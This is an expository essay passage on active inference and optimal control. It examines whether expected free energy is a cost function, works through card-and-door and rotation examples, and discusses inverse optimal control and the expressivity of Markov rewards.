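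Specialists don't agree on whether to use the word "cost". *Expected Free Energy-based Planning* (2025), a paper from the active inference literature, introduces its central quantity under the heading "The Expected Free Energy Cost Function". *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) maintains that active inference needs no explicit reward function. But it also calls active inference a form of control as inference, which it describes as a reformulation of optimal control.

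Gottwald and Braun think that the choice between utilities and probabilities matters less than how a theory combines goals with predictions to produce an action. The example with costs of 0, 1 and 3 supports their view. Two agents have the same preference prior and make the same predictions, but the one that averages the surprises takes the first action, while the one that assumes it will succeed favours the second.

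## Expected free energy as an objective for choosing plans

In both of the 2012 schemes, the agent finds its actions without giving any plan a score. From 2015 on, Friston and his colleagues let the agent compare plans directly. It computes a number $G$ for each one, the expected free energy, and believes in advance that it will follow plans for which $G$ is low. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference*, write this prior belief as

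$$P(\mathbf a) \propto e^{-\gamma G(\mathbf a)}$$

Here $\mathbf a$ is a plan and $\gamma$ is a precision that sets how strongly the agent favours better plans. The agent infers its own plan. After some observations, it also considers how well each plan explains them, so a plan's probability becomes proportional to $e^{-F-\gamma G}$, where $F$ is the variational free energy of the past observations under that plan. The agent then predicts its next observation by averaging over the plans, and acts to make the prediction true, much as the reflexes do in the account of movement.

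### Two ways to split the score

For one future step, let $Q(x|\mathbf a)$ be the agent's prediction of the hidden state under a plan, $Q(o|\mathbf a)$ its prediction of the observation, and $P^*(o)$ its preference prior. The score is

$$G(\mathbf a) = E_{Q(o,x|\mathbf a)}\big[\ln Q(x|\mathbf a) - \ln Q(x|o,\mathbf a) - \ln P^*(o)\big]$$

and a longer plan's score is the sum over its steps. The distribution $Q(x|o,\mathbf a)$ is what the agent would believe about the state after seeing $o$. The first two terms therefore compare the belief before an observation with the belief after it. Their average is a KL divergence with a minus sign:

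$$G(\mathbf a) = -E_{Q(o|\mathbf a)}[\ln P^*(o)] - E_{Q(o|\mathbf a)}\Big[D_{KL}\big(Q(x|o,\mathbf a)\,\|\,Q(x|\mathbf a)\big)\Big]$$

The first part of expected free energy is the expected surprise under the preference prior. Researchers call its negative pragmatic value. The second part subtracts the expected information gain, or epistemic value, which is how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs.

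The other split uses Bayes' rule, by which $Q(x|\mathbf a)/Q(x|o,\mathbf a)$ equals $Q(o|\mathbf a)/P(o|x)$. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$G(\mathbf a) = D_{KL}\big(Q(o|\mathbf a)\,\|\,P^*(o)\big) + E_{Q(x|\mathbf a)}\big[H[P(o|x)]\big]$$

The first term, risk, measures the gap between what the agent predicts and what it prefers. Because risk compares whole distributions, the agent can prefer a mixture of outcomes to any single one. The second term, ambiguity, is the average entropy of the observation when the state is known, and it is high when the agent's senses are noisy.

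### A card and two doors

Suppose food is behind one of two doors, with equal probability, and the agent has two steps. At the first, it can walk past a blank wall or make a detour past a card that shows which door has the food. At the second, it opens the left or the right door. Seeing the wall or finding food costs 0, seeing the card costs 0.4 because of the detour, and finding nothing costs 3. The exponential formula turns these costs into a preference prior under which the surprise of each observation equals its cost plus 1.221.

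The table gives the scores for the first step. It includes a smudged card, which the agent reads correctly 80 per cent of the time, and a card that somebody filled in by tossing a coin.

| First step | Expected surprise | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 1.221 | 0 | 1.221 | 0 | 1.221 |
| Clear card | 1.621 | 0.693 | 0.928 | 0 | 0.928 |
| Smudged card | 1.621 | 0.193 | 0.928 | 0.500 | 1.428 |
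| Coin-toss card | 1.621 | 0 | 0.928 | 0.693 | 1.621 |

Expected surprise minus information gain gives the same $G$ as risk plus ambiguity. Choosing the clear card gives a lower $G$ than going straight on because its information gain, $\ln 2$ or 0.693 nats, is more than the 0.4 that the detour adds to expected surprise.

The second step adds 2.028 to every plan's score, whether or not the agent has passed the card. A plan is a fixed sequence, so an agent following "card, then left" opens the left door even if the card indicates the right-hand one. The full scores are 2.956 for a plan that begins with the clear card and 3.249 for one that goes straight on and guesses. With $\gamma$ at 1, the agent gives the two plans that begin with the card a combined probability of 0.57, and if it takes the more probable first action, it goes to the card. It then rescores the remaining plans with its new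 belief and opens the correct door. Its total cost is 0.4, compared with an average of 1.5 for guessing.

The scoring does not represent the agent using the card to choose a door. Information gain works as a bonus for learning, and the agent benefits later, when it plans again.

### The return of a cost

An agent seems to have a cost function if it computes a number for every plan, sums it over time steps and favours the plans with the lowest totals. It also has one in the most demanding sense, because it computes with that number when deciding what to do. In contrast, the mountain-car agent of 2012 had a goal and a model but never summed any quantity over a whole trip.

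Proponents themselves often describe $G$ as a cost or an objective. Friston and colleagues label the risk term "expected cost" in their 2017 derivation. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls expected free energy "a fairly universal objective function" because it shares terms with theories ranging from the design of experiments to control as inference. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the cost of carrying out a plan.

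Calling the exponential a prior belief doesn't change this very much. The formula is the softmax rule that economists and machine-learning researchers use for agents that choose noisily between options of different value. The agent needs the values of $G$ first, whether we say that it chooses by that rule or that it believes it will and acts accordingly.

The objection goes further than vocabulary. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, shows that $G$ obeys a recursion like the Bellman equation: the score of a plan is the score of its first step plus the score of the remainder, starting from the belief the agent predicts it will have by then. An engineer can therefore treat the agent's belief as the state and the negative of the one-step score as the reward, and find a policy over beliefs that does as well as the best plan. (This relies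 on an approximation that lets the score separate into time steps, which most work on active inference also uses.)

### Scores that depend on belief

A defender can answer that $G$ isn't a cost in the usual sense, because it depends on what the agent believes as well as on what happens. The clear card has a score of 0.928 when the agent doesn't know where the food is. If the agent already knows, it learns nothing from the card and the score is 1.621, even though the length of the detour and the agent's preferences haven't changed.

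No fixed table of costs for states and actions can reproduce the information gain from the card. With such a table, the expected cost of an action is a weighted average over the possible states, so an agent that thinks two states equally likely must expect a cost halfway between the costs it would expect if it were certain of each. But the information gain is zero if the agent is certain which side the food is on, whether left or right, and 0.693 if it thinks both sides equally likely.

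But control theory has had costs of this kind for some time. Wei describes a family of extended POMDPs, proposed by Araya and colleagues in 2010, in which the designer defines the reward directly on the agent's belief. Researchers use them when reducing uncertainty is the main aim, as in exploring an area, and can add a reward for reaching a goal. A typical reward is the negative of the entropy that the agent expects to have left after its next observation:

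$$R(b,a) = -E\big[H[b'(x'|o',b,a)]\big]$$

where $b$ is the belief now and $b'$ the belief after the next observation. In the example, this reward is 0 for the clear card and −0.693 for going straight on, which is the same difference as in the information gain. An agent that adds this reward to the ordinary costs therefore scores the first step just as the active inference agent does, apart from a constant. The defender's reply shows that $G$ is not a cost on outcomes, but a cost on beliefs is still a cost.

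The two rewards can favour different actions when actions change the hidden state. The POMDP reward depends on how certain the agent is, whereas information gain depends on how much it learns. For example, suppose the agent knows where the food is but can press a button that reshuffles it and then displays its new position. Each press gains the agent 0.693 nats but leaves it exactly as certain as before, so pressing the button does not increase its POMDP reward. Wei makes the corresponding mathematical point that the POMDP reward is convex in the belief, which favours certainty, while the active inference reward is concave, so gathering information may distract the agent from its task.

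$G$ is a particular belief-dependent cost with a fixed relative weighting of preferences and information. It is a substantive proposal about how agents behave, and its merits can be assessed.

### What information is worth

An ordinary POMDP agent will also go to the card, even with no bonus for information. Its costs depend only on what happens, but it plans with policies over beliefs, so it accounts for choosing a door after reading the card. It compares a cost of 0.4 for the card with 1.5 for guessing. Economists define the value of information as the improvement in the best expected result when the decision can depend on the observation. For the clear card, this value is 1.5 before subtracting the cost of the detour.

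Wei compares three agents that differ in how they plan. The optimal agent expects to revise its beliefs as it goes. The naive agent revises its beliefs when observations arrive, but it plans as if it will never observe anything again, so it sees no reason to pay for the card. The active inference agent predicts its future beliefs as the naive agent does, but adds information gain to its reward. Wei argues that this addition makes up for part of what the naive agent loses.

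The main theorem puts a ceiling on how far each agent falls short of the optimal one. If $J$ is the total discounted reward, $\delta$ the discount factor and $I$ the average information gain along the optimal agent's path, then

$$J_{\text{optimal}} - J_{\text{naive}} \le B, \qquad J_{\text{optimal}} - J_{\text{active inference}} \le B - \frac{C+1}{1-\delta}\,I$$

The upper bound $B$ grows with the information gain and with the square of the planning horizon. $C$ limits how much more often either agent encounters a given belief-action pair than the optimal agent does. The upper bound is lower for active inference, and the gap grows with the information available.

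This support is limited, because a lower ceiling on the shortfall does not prove that the shortfall is smaller. Wei also assumes that the active inference agent's choices are, by one measure, at least as close to optimal as the naive agent's, which is part of what one would like to prove. He assumes that preferences are strong enough to keep the agent from being distracted, and that each step brings at least 2 nats of information, about as much as the agent would gain by learning which of seven equally likely doors hides the food. Wei calls his assumptions conservative and points out that in many real problems the hidden information runs out quickly, so the three agents behave almost alike.

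In the example, the bonus can make the agent seek too much information or too little, because it doesn't depend on how much a wrong guess costs. If an empty room costs 0.6 instead of 3, guessing costs 0.3 on average and the detour isn't worth 0.4, but the agent still makes it. If every cost is ten times as high, the agent should accept a detour costing 4 to avoid an expected loss of 15. Instead, it compares the 4 with the same 0.693 nats and guesses. At the original costs, the smudged card is also worth reading, at 0.4 plus a 20 per cent chance of losing 3, or 1.0 in total, but the agent walks past it.

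Engineers have used similar bonuses as shortcuts because solving a POMDP exactly is usually too hard. Some older methods switch between pursuing the goal and reducing uncertainty, depending on how uncertain the agent is. Wei notes the resemblance and adds that calculating information gain can itself require a lot of computation.

### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, asked when an active inference agent takes the actions that solve the Bellman equation. Friston is a co-author, so the limits the paper identifies in the standard scheme come from its own proponents. Da Costa and colleagues give the agent a correct model of how states change and a preference prior proportional to $e^{\beta R(x)}$, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers states with higher reward.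 Their results hold in the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity, which puts all the preference on the states with the highest reward. In that limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest $G$ also has the highest expected reward of any fixed sequence. If several sequences tie, the agent picks those that leave its future states most varied, which they describe as keeping its options open.

The best fixed sequence of actions can still be worse than the best policy. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard scheme matches the Bellman solution when the agent plans one step ahead, but does not match it over longer horizons. Bellman's recursion assumes that the agent will respond as well as possible to the next state. For each action, the standard scheme instead adds up the weights of all the fixed sequences that begin with it, including those that would make no sense once the agent saw which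 state it had reached.

The card example shows how this can fail when the agent plans two steps ahead. Raising $\beta$ multiplies the costs but leaves the information gain unchanged. Once $\beta$ is above 1.73, the cost of the detour exceeds the information gain of 0.693, and the agent stops going to the card. The limit of large $\beta$, which makes active inference maximise reward over one step, therefore also removes the incentive to seek information that helped the agent do well over two steps.

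A recursive version, called sophisticated inference, corrects this. When the agent can see the state, it scores an action by

$$G(a_t|x_t) = D_{KL}\big(Q(x_{t+1}|a_t,x_t)\,\|\,P^*(x_{t+1})\big) + E\Big[\min_{a'} G(a'|x_{t+1})\Big]$$

The second term is the score of the best next action in each state that might follow, averaged over those states. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the same limit this version gives the Bellman solution over any finite number of steps. The result extends to hidden states if the agent infers them exactly, but the sophisticated scheme used in practice generally infers them only approximately. Da Costa and colleagues expect this scheme to "vastly outperform" the standard one on most tasks where the aim is reward.

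With this recursion, the agent in the example takes into account that it will choose the door after reading the card. Without the constants, the card scores 0.4 − 0.693 = −0.293, and going straight on scores 1.5 − 0.693 = 0.807. The difference is 1.1, exactly what the card saves. Information gain no longer affects the choice, because on either route the agent finds out where the food was and counts that discovery once. The same holds at the lower and higher stakes and for the smudged card, and the recursive agent chooses correctly in every case.

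An agent that minimises expected free energy can still take a detour to learn useless facts. Suppose a newspaper that reports how a coin landed replaces the card. If the agent's model treats the coin as a hidden state, reading the paper brings 0.693 nats for a detour of 0.4, so the agent reads it and then guesses a door. If the modeller treats the toss as noise, the same newspaper is ambiguous and the agent ignores it. A POMDP agent with ordinary costs ignores the newspaper in both cases. Wei identifies the same weakness more generally. The recursive scheme already includes the value of information, so the information bonus is added on top of that value, and only strong enough preferences keep the bonus from mattering. In this example, any $\beta$ above 1.73 is enough.

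The recursive version also makes the objection about costs harder to avoid, because it has the form of the Bellman equation, with risk as the cost of each step and $G$ as the cost-to-go. It recovers optimal control by doing the backward induction that the 2012 schemes left out.

Da Costa and colleagues doubt that maximising reward is the right standard for people. They cite experiments in which people explore both at random and by seeking out what they don't know. They acknowledge that this behaviour doesn't settle the matter, because exploring usually brings more reward later.

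### Does G follow from minimising free energy?

If minimising variational free energy required an agent to minimise expected free energy, there would be a better reason to choose plans by $G$ than by other costs. Friston and colleagues argue that it does, because everything about the agent changes to minimise free energy, including its beliefs about plans. Since those beliefs concern observations the agent doesn't have yet, it should expect to follow the plans that, in their words, "minimize the free energy of beliefs about the future".

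Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept the premise and dispute the formula. Variational free energy compares the agent's belief after an observation with its model. Carrying that over to future observations, and averaging over them, gives what they call the free energy of the future:

$$\text{FEF}(\mathbf a) = E_{Q(o,x|\mathbf a)}\big[\ln Q(x|o) - \ln \tilde P(o,x)\big]$$

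$$G(\mathbf a) = E_{Q(o,x|\mathbf a)}\big[\ln Q(x|\mathbf a) - \ln \tilde P(o,x)\big]$$

Here $\tilde P$ is the generative model with the preferences built in. The formulas differ only in the first term, where $G$ uses the belief before the observation instead of the belief after it. $G$ therefore equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to explore is in $G$ "by construction".

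They also say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because one way of writing it contains information gain with a plus sign. Whether it does depends on how the preferences enter the model. With preferences entered as in the derivation above, the formula reduces to expected surprise, and the agent is indifferent to information. It would go straight on, because that plan scores 1.221 against 1.621 for the alternative. Their main point requires only the weaker claim that nothing in the extension rewards learning.

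A related dispute is whether expected free energy, $G$, is an upper bound on expected surprise, as variational free energy is on surprise. If the agent's inference is accurate, $G$ equals expected surprise minus information gain. Minimising $G$ can therefore raise expected surprise, as it does at the first step for an agent that goes to the card. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) states that expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of a future state. The two claims needn't conflict, because the 2019 result is about the states of a system that settles into a steady state, whereas the claim by Millidge and colleagues is about preferred observations. But this means the 2019 result doesn't automatically apply to an agent with a preference prior in a maze. According to Wei, the derivation from physics also assumes that an agent's future actions and observations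 have matching entropy, and nobody has established whether real environments meet that condition.

Champion and colleagues find four formulas for expected free energy in the literature and ask whether all four follow from one definition. Two are the splits derived above, and the other two attach the preferences to hidden states instead of observations. Much of the literature uses the letter $P$ for both the preferences and the model's predictions, which makes it easy to mistakenly combine terms from the two distributions when applying Bayes' rule. To keep the distributions apart, Champion and colleagues give the agent a forecast of what will happen and a separate target for what it wants.

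The other three formulas can be derived from risk over observations plus ambiguity, though the two state-based ones are only upper bounds on it. The proof requires the target to link states and observations in the same way as the forecast, which limits the preferences an agent can have. Suppose a thermometer is right 60 per cent of the time and the agent wants warm readings 80 per cent of the time. Even a room that is always warm gives warm readings only 60 per cent of the time. Solving for the matching preferences over states gives 2 for warm and −1 for cold, which are not probabilities. With this thermometer, the preferred probability of a warm reading must be between 0.4 and 0.6.

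A modeller who uses only the first two formulas can ignore this restriction, since the two are equal for any preferences over observations. The more serious finding is that nobody has justified the starting definition. Champion and colleagues identify another definition that is justified, but only the two formulas with preferences over states follow from it.

Several researchers have tried to get planning from a single objective. Millidge and colleagues propose the free energy of the expected future, which is the KL divergence between everything the agent predicts and everything it desires:

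$$D_{KL}\big(Q(o,x|\mathbf a)\,\|\,\tilde P(o,x)\big)$$

This objective is easier to motivate than $G$, and it becomes ordinary variational free energy once the observations have been made. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) includes the choice of plan in the same divergence and shows that the minimum gives each plan a probability proportional to the exponential of its negative score, so the softmax rule needs no separate assumption. But this derivation would work with any score, as Sweeney and colleagues show by minimising the average score plus a penalty for departing from habit.

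A drawback of the new objective is that it loses the ambiguity term when preferences are over observations, leaving only risk. In the table, all three cards have a risk of 0.928, against 1.221 for going straight, so the agent would make the detour even for the card that somebody filled in by tossing a coin. Millidge and colleagues present this attraction to unpredictable observations as an additional exploratory drive, but here the agent gains nothing from it.

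More recent work hasn't removed the need for a choice. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) takes "expected free energy" literally, as the average of variational free energy over future observations, and contrasts this with the standard definition in the literature. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) plans by minimising a single variational free energy, but for a model with added priors that favour informative plans. Nuijten and colleagues (2026) likewise needed extra terms to make their planner gather information. A single objective is therefore possible if the designer builds a preference for informative plans into the model.

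Sweeney and colleagues call the minimisation of $G$ "a modeling postulate", comparable to decision theory's assumption that agents maximise expected utility. That seems the fairest description of its present status. Under this description, $G$ can be tested like any other proposed cost, including on whether it predicts when people will pay for information and how much.

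## Whether expectations can specify behaviour that no cost function can

The exponential formula converts between a preference prior over outcomes and a cost. But active inference agents can also hold a prior belief about how they will move from one state to the next, and many score a plan by the whole distribution of outcomes they predict from it. Each of these features supports an argument that expectations can specify behaviour that no cost function can.

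### Motion in circles

The first argument comes from Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*. They describe an agent by its flow, $f(x)$, the velocity with which it moves when it is in state $x$. A theorem named after Hermann von Helmholtz splits a flow into two parts:

$$f = \Gamma\,\nabla V + \nabla\times W$$

The first part climbs the slope of a function $V$, at a rate that depends on $\Gamma$, the strength of the random fluctuations. The second part circulates, with as much flowing into any small region as out of it. Friston and Ao define $V$ as the logarithm of the long-run probability of finding the agent in each state, and call it value. The circulating part then runs along contours of equal value.

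Suppose an agent walks anticlockwise round a circle of radius 1 at speed 1, so that its flow is $(-y, x)$. If this flow were the gradient of some function $V$, then $V$ would increase over each lap by the line integral of the flow around the circle, which is $2\pi$. But the agent ends each lap where it started, so $V$ must return to its original value, and therefore no such function exists.

Now add a pull towards the circle. With $r$ as the distance from the centre and $\Gamma$ set to 1, the flow is

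$$f = (1-r^2)\,(x,y) + \omega\,(-y,x)$$

The value function $V = r^2/2 - r^4/4$ does not depend on the turning speed $\omega$, so it is the same for an agent that circles clockwise, one that circles anticlockwise and one that walks to the circle and stops. Friston and Ao also derive a cost from each flow. Without fluctuations, this cost is the rate at which value rises along the flow, here $r^2(1-r^2)^2$, which is also the same for all three agents.

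So every flow has a cost function of this kind, but the cost function doesn't determine the flow; in their words, "one cannot specify any flow with a cost-function". Their example is the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system of three variables that never comes to rest. They conclude that optimal control can only describe agents that move to a fixed point and stay there, "agents who would optimally do nothing". A modeller can, however, write any flow into a prior belief about motion.

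Researchers still make versions of this argument. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* uses the same split to describe agents that keep returning to states they have visited. In *Deep hybrid models*, Priorelli and Stoianov (2024) write that value functions might restrict the motions an agent can learn, whereas a model that encodes goals as prior beliefs can produce handwriting or walking.

### Pricing movements as well as places

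In the form of optimal control that Friston and Ao discuss, the cost depends only on the state. Engineers usually make it depend on the action as well. Suppose that the agent chooses its velocity $u$ directly and pays $q(x) + \tfrac12|u|^2$, a price for where it is plus a price for effort. If $J$ is the cost-to-go, the best velocity minimises $\tfrac12|u|^2 + u\cdot\nabla J$, which gives

$$u = -\nabla J$$

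This agent moves straight down the slope of its cost-to-go, whatever $q$ is, so it can't circle. Friston and Ao are therefore right for costs of this form.

But an engineer can also write the cost

$$c(x,u) = |u - f(x)|^2$$

where $f$ is any flow at all. An agent that moves with velocity $f(x)$ never pays anything, and an agent that does anything else does pay. The optimal flow is therefore $f$, and it may be a circle or the Lorenz attractor. The cost-to-go is zero everywhere, so there is no slope to follow and the cost itself does all the work.

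Multiplying out the square shows what makes the difference:

$$|u-f(x)|^2 = |u|^2 - 2\,u\cdot f(x) + |f(x)|^2$$

The first term measures effort, and the last is a cost that depends only on the agent's state. The middle term rewards the agent for moving along $f$. Over a whole path, this reward adds up to twice the line integral of $f$. If $f$ is the gradient of some $V$, the total depends only on where the path starts and ends, so a reward for the final state would have the same effect. If $f$ rotates, the agent receives the reward again on every lap, $4\pi$ in the case of the circle, and no reward for the final state can replace it.

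The Helmholtz argument therefore shows only that gradient ascent on a value of states can't produce rotation, not that cost functions in general can't specify it.

Even costs on states alone can specify more behaviour than the argument suggests. An agent with mass chooses its acceleration, so its velocity is part of its state. A cost on states can therefore penalise both being off the circle and having the wrong velocity at a given point on it. An agent that keeps circling correctly then incurs no cost. The same applies to the account in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), in which optimal control moves the hidden states up the gradient of value. The agent can only choose among the movements its body allows. The underpowered car on the hillside has to roll away from its parking place first, and an optimal controller would make it do so. Friston and Ao accept that value is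 enough to specify a policy if the environment permits flows without rotation, but an agent with a model of what each action does can choose actions by value in other environments too.

Friston and Ao's own simulation uses a cost function to set how much friction a car expects at each position. Far from the target the cost is 1, which the car's model treats as negative friction, so the car expects to speed up. At the target the cost is −31, so the car expects to stop. The real friction is the same everywhere, but the car uses its engine to produce the motion it expects. It wanders until it reaches the target and then stays there. The scheme doesn't require computing a value function, though Friston and Ao acknowledge that it is less efficient at keeping the total cost low.

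In a second version, the car becomes sated at the target and loses its satiety over time. It spends most of its time at the bottom of the valley and regularly drives up the hill. Friston and Ao present this wandering as something that optimal control cannot explain. But an engineer could add hunger to the state, let it rise by itself and attach a cost to it. The optimal agent would then return for food repeatedly.

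The velocity-field cost is also closer to active inference than it looks. Suppose an agent expects its velocity to be $f(x)$ plus Gaussian noise with precision $\pi$. The surprise of actually moving with velocity $\dot x$ is then

$$\tfrac12\,\pi\,|\dot x - f(x)|^2$$

plus a constant. This is the velocity-field cost multiplied by $\pi/2$, and Friston and Ao's agent computes the same difference between predicted and actual motion as one of its prediction errors. A prior over movements and a cost on movements can specify the same flows. A prior that covers only places has the same trouble with rotation as a cost that covers only places.

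### Kalman's inverse problem

Control theorists had studied the general question since the 1960s. In the inverse problem of optimal control, one starts with a controller and looks for a cost that makes it optimal. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who analysed it for linear systems with quadratic costs. Later researchers extended his work to nonlinear costs, to systems with several controls and to Markov decision processes.

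Kalman found that some perfectly good controllers aren't optimal for any cost of the usual form. Suppose an object drifts away from zero at a rate equal to its distance, so that $\dot x = x + u$, and a controller applies $u = -kx$. Any $k$ above 1 brings the object back. If the cost is $qx^2 + u^2$ with $q$ positive, the best gain is

$$k = 1+\sqrt{1+q}$$

which is always more than 2. A controller with a gain of 1.5 works, but no trade-off between distance and effort makes it optimal.

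This behaviour is optimal for another cost, though. Suppose the cost is $\dot x^2 + \tfrac14 x^2$, which penalises speed instead of effort. The optimal velocity is then $-\tfrac12 x$, and the agent must apply $u = -1.5x$ to achieve it against the drift. Written in terms of the control, this cost is $(u+x)^2+\tfrac14x^2$, which contains a cross term, $2xu$, as the velocity-field cost does.

*Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) gives a condition very close to the Helmholtz argument. Feedback $u = Kx$ over a fixed period can minimise an ordinary quadratic cost only if $KB$ is symmetric, where the matrix $B$ determines how the controls move the state. If the agent sets its velocity directly, $B$ is the identity, so $K$ itself must be symmetric. A linear flow $Kx$ is the gradient of a function exactly when $K$ is symmetric. So for linear systems without drift, the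 ordinary quadratic cost excludes rotation, as Friston and Ao say it should.

The restriction disappears if the cost can include cross terms. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) proves that every linear feedback that makes the system settle is then optimal for some quadratic cost that is positive whenever the state or the control is not zero. This includes feedback that brings the state to rest along a spiral. One of the paper's proofs starts from the cost $(u+\hat Kx)^\top\Gamma\,(u+\hat Kx)$, where $u=-\hat Kx$ is the given feedback and $\Gamma$ is any positive-definite matrix. This is the linear version of the velocity-field cost, and its cost-to-go is again zero.

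They also show that a restriction to fixed points can come from a requirement that the designer adds to the cost. In one example, the given feedback makes the state grow by 10 per cent at each step, and the matching cost is zero for an agent that follows this feedback. If the designer also requires the state to settle at zero, this rules out the endless growth, and the best controller instead makes the state shrink by about 9 per cent per step.

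Similar constructions exist for some nonlinear systems. *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization* (2025) starts with controllers that bring a unicycle to a given position and heading, then constructs the cost functions they minimise. The penalty on forward speed depends on the distance to the target and becomes infinite at the target. This is sensible, even if it sounds contrived, because it discourages movement away from the target once the unicycle has arrived.

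The trick is even simpler for problems with discrete states, where the cost can be 0 for the action that the given policy would take and 1 for every other action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal for some reward, and call this form of the problem "rather trivial". The agency-free scheme of Friston and colleagues copies a policy into prior beliefs in much the same way.

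Writing a cost that copies a policy is trivial because the modeller has to know the behaviour first. Such a cost also can't adapt when the world changes. If the drift in the example above disappears, the agent whose cost penalises speed and distance will reduce its control from $-1.5x$ to $-0.5x$, while an agent with the cost $(u+1.5x)^2$ will keep applying $-1.5x$. The two agents behave identically until then. Zanon and Bemporad prove that infinitely many costs generally fit the same feedback, so an observer has to change the conditions to find out which one is right. A prior belief that copies a whole flow is no more adaptable than a cost that copies a policy.

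### Preferring a mixture

The second argument concerns risk, the term in expected free energy that measures the KL divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes. Suppose an agent's preference prior gives one outcome a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. The agent can choose either outcome for certain, or a lottery that yields them with the same probabilities as the prior.

| | KL divergence | Expected surprise |
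|---|---|---|
| First outcome for certain | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Second outcome for certain | 1.204 | 1.204 |
| 70/30 lottery | 0 | 0.611 |

An agent that minimises expected surprise takes the first outcome, whereas one that minimises the divergence between its predictions and its preferences takes the lottery, because the lottery makes them match exactly.

No fixed cost on the two outcomes can reproduce this second choice. Let $C(A)$ be the expected cost of an option $A$. Expected cost is an average over outcomes, so a lottery that gives $A$ with probability $\lambda$ and $B$ otherwise has an expected cost of

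$$\lambda\, C(A) + (1-\lambda)\, C(B)$$

This lies between $C(A)$ and $C(B)$, or equals both if they are the same, so it can never be lower than both. The proof works for any number of outcomes and any costs. It doesn't apply to the divergence, because the divergence isn't an average of fixed numbers. The divergence equals expected surprise minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, and mixing adds entropy.

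In this case, expectations specify behaviour that no cost on outcomes can. The behaviour also violates the fourth condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem, which requires that mixing two options in the same proportion with a third does not change their order. The agent prefers the first outcome to the second. When each is mixed half and half with the first outcome, the choice is between the first outcome for certain and an even lottery over the two. The agent now prefers the lottery, which has a divergence of 0.087, against 0.357 for the certain outcome.

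A preference for mixtures isn't always foolish. A parent with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to handing it to either child. The usual defence of the parent is that getting the sweet after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it through favouritism. A cost that distinguishes the two will make the parent toss the coin once and be content to stop there.

The agent in the table never wants to keep the outcome it has drawn, unless its preferences also take account of how it got there. Once the lottery has produced the first outcome, the agent faces that outcome for certain, with a divergence of 0.357. It will prefer another draw if offered one, and will accept some extra cost to get it. If the lottery has produced the second outcome, it will accept an even higher cost.

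The KL term doesn't ensure variety over time either. Suppose a designer wants an agent to divide its time 70/30 between two rooms, and sets its preferred probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. The agent plans ten hours ahead and scores each hour separately, with lower scores being better. A timetable of seven hours in the first room and three in the second gives the desired split, but it leaves no uncertainty about where the agent will be in any hour, so it scores 7 × 0.357 + 3 × 1.204 = 6.11. Staying in the first room throughout scores 3.57. The best plan is to choose a room at random every hour with 70/30 odds, which scores 0.

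As with the newspaper that reports a coin toss, the full score favours the lottery only if the modeller treats the draw as a hidden state. If the modeller treats it as noise, ambiguity adds 0.611 to the lottery's score and the agent chooses the option that guarantees the first outcome. The agent's preference for the mixture is therefore a preference for learning the result of the draw, and an engineer could reproduce it with a cost on beliefs. The agent is richer than one with a fixed cost on outcomes, but in this example the extra term adds nothing most designers would want.

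A designer who cares about proportions can score the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. Let $d(x)$ be that share. An ordinary cost gives the total $\sum_x d(x)\,c(x)$, which is again an average, so it can't favour a 70/30 split over both extremes. The divergence between $d$ and a target distribution can favour that split, and it scores the timetable of seven hours and three the same as drawing lots. Danijar Hafner and others, including Friston, have described a variety of tasks as reducing the distance to a target distribution. Here too, an ordinary cost can produce the split if the state includes a clock, because the designer can then assign a higher cost to being in the wrong room at a given hour.

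### What Markov rewards leave out

Reinforcement learning has its own version of this debate. A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, and sometimes on the next state, but not on earlier history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of tasks that no Markov reward can express, although researchers in the field often assume that such rewards can express any goal. The examples cover three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the paths an agent might follow.

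One of their examples is a grid on which the agent must always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. The failure is easier to explain with a smaller case. An agent passes through two states whatever it does, and it has two actions. It is supposed to use each action in exactly one of the states. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the total rewards from the two actions in the first state, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ those in the second. The acceptable policies earn $p_1+q_2$ and $p_2+q_1$, and the unacceptable ones earn $p_1+q_1$ and $p_2+q_2$. Both pairs have the same sum, so if the acceptable policies earn the same as each other, the unacceptable ones can't both earn less.

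Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists. They tried it on small random environments, most with four states and three actions, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the proportion of such sets rose as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Some of the failures disappear under a looser standard, which allows acceptable policies to differ in value as long as they all have higher value than the unacceptable ones.

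Another of their examples, which requires a reward to distinguish between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, is less troubling. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats a preference between policies as a preference between the distributions of outcomes they produce. On that reading, the reward doesn't need to distinguish between these two policies, because they produce the same distribution.

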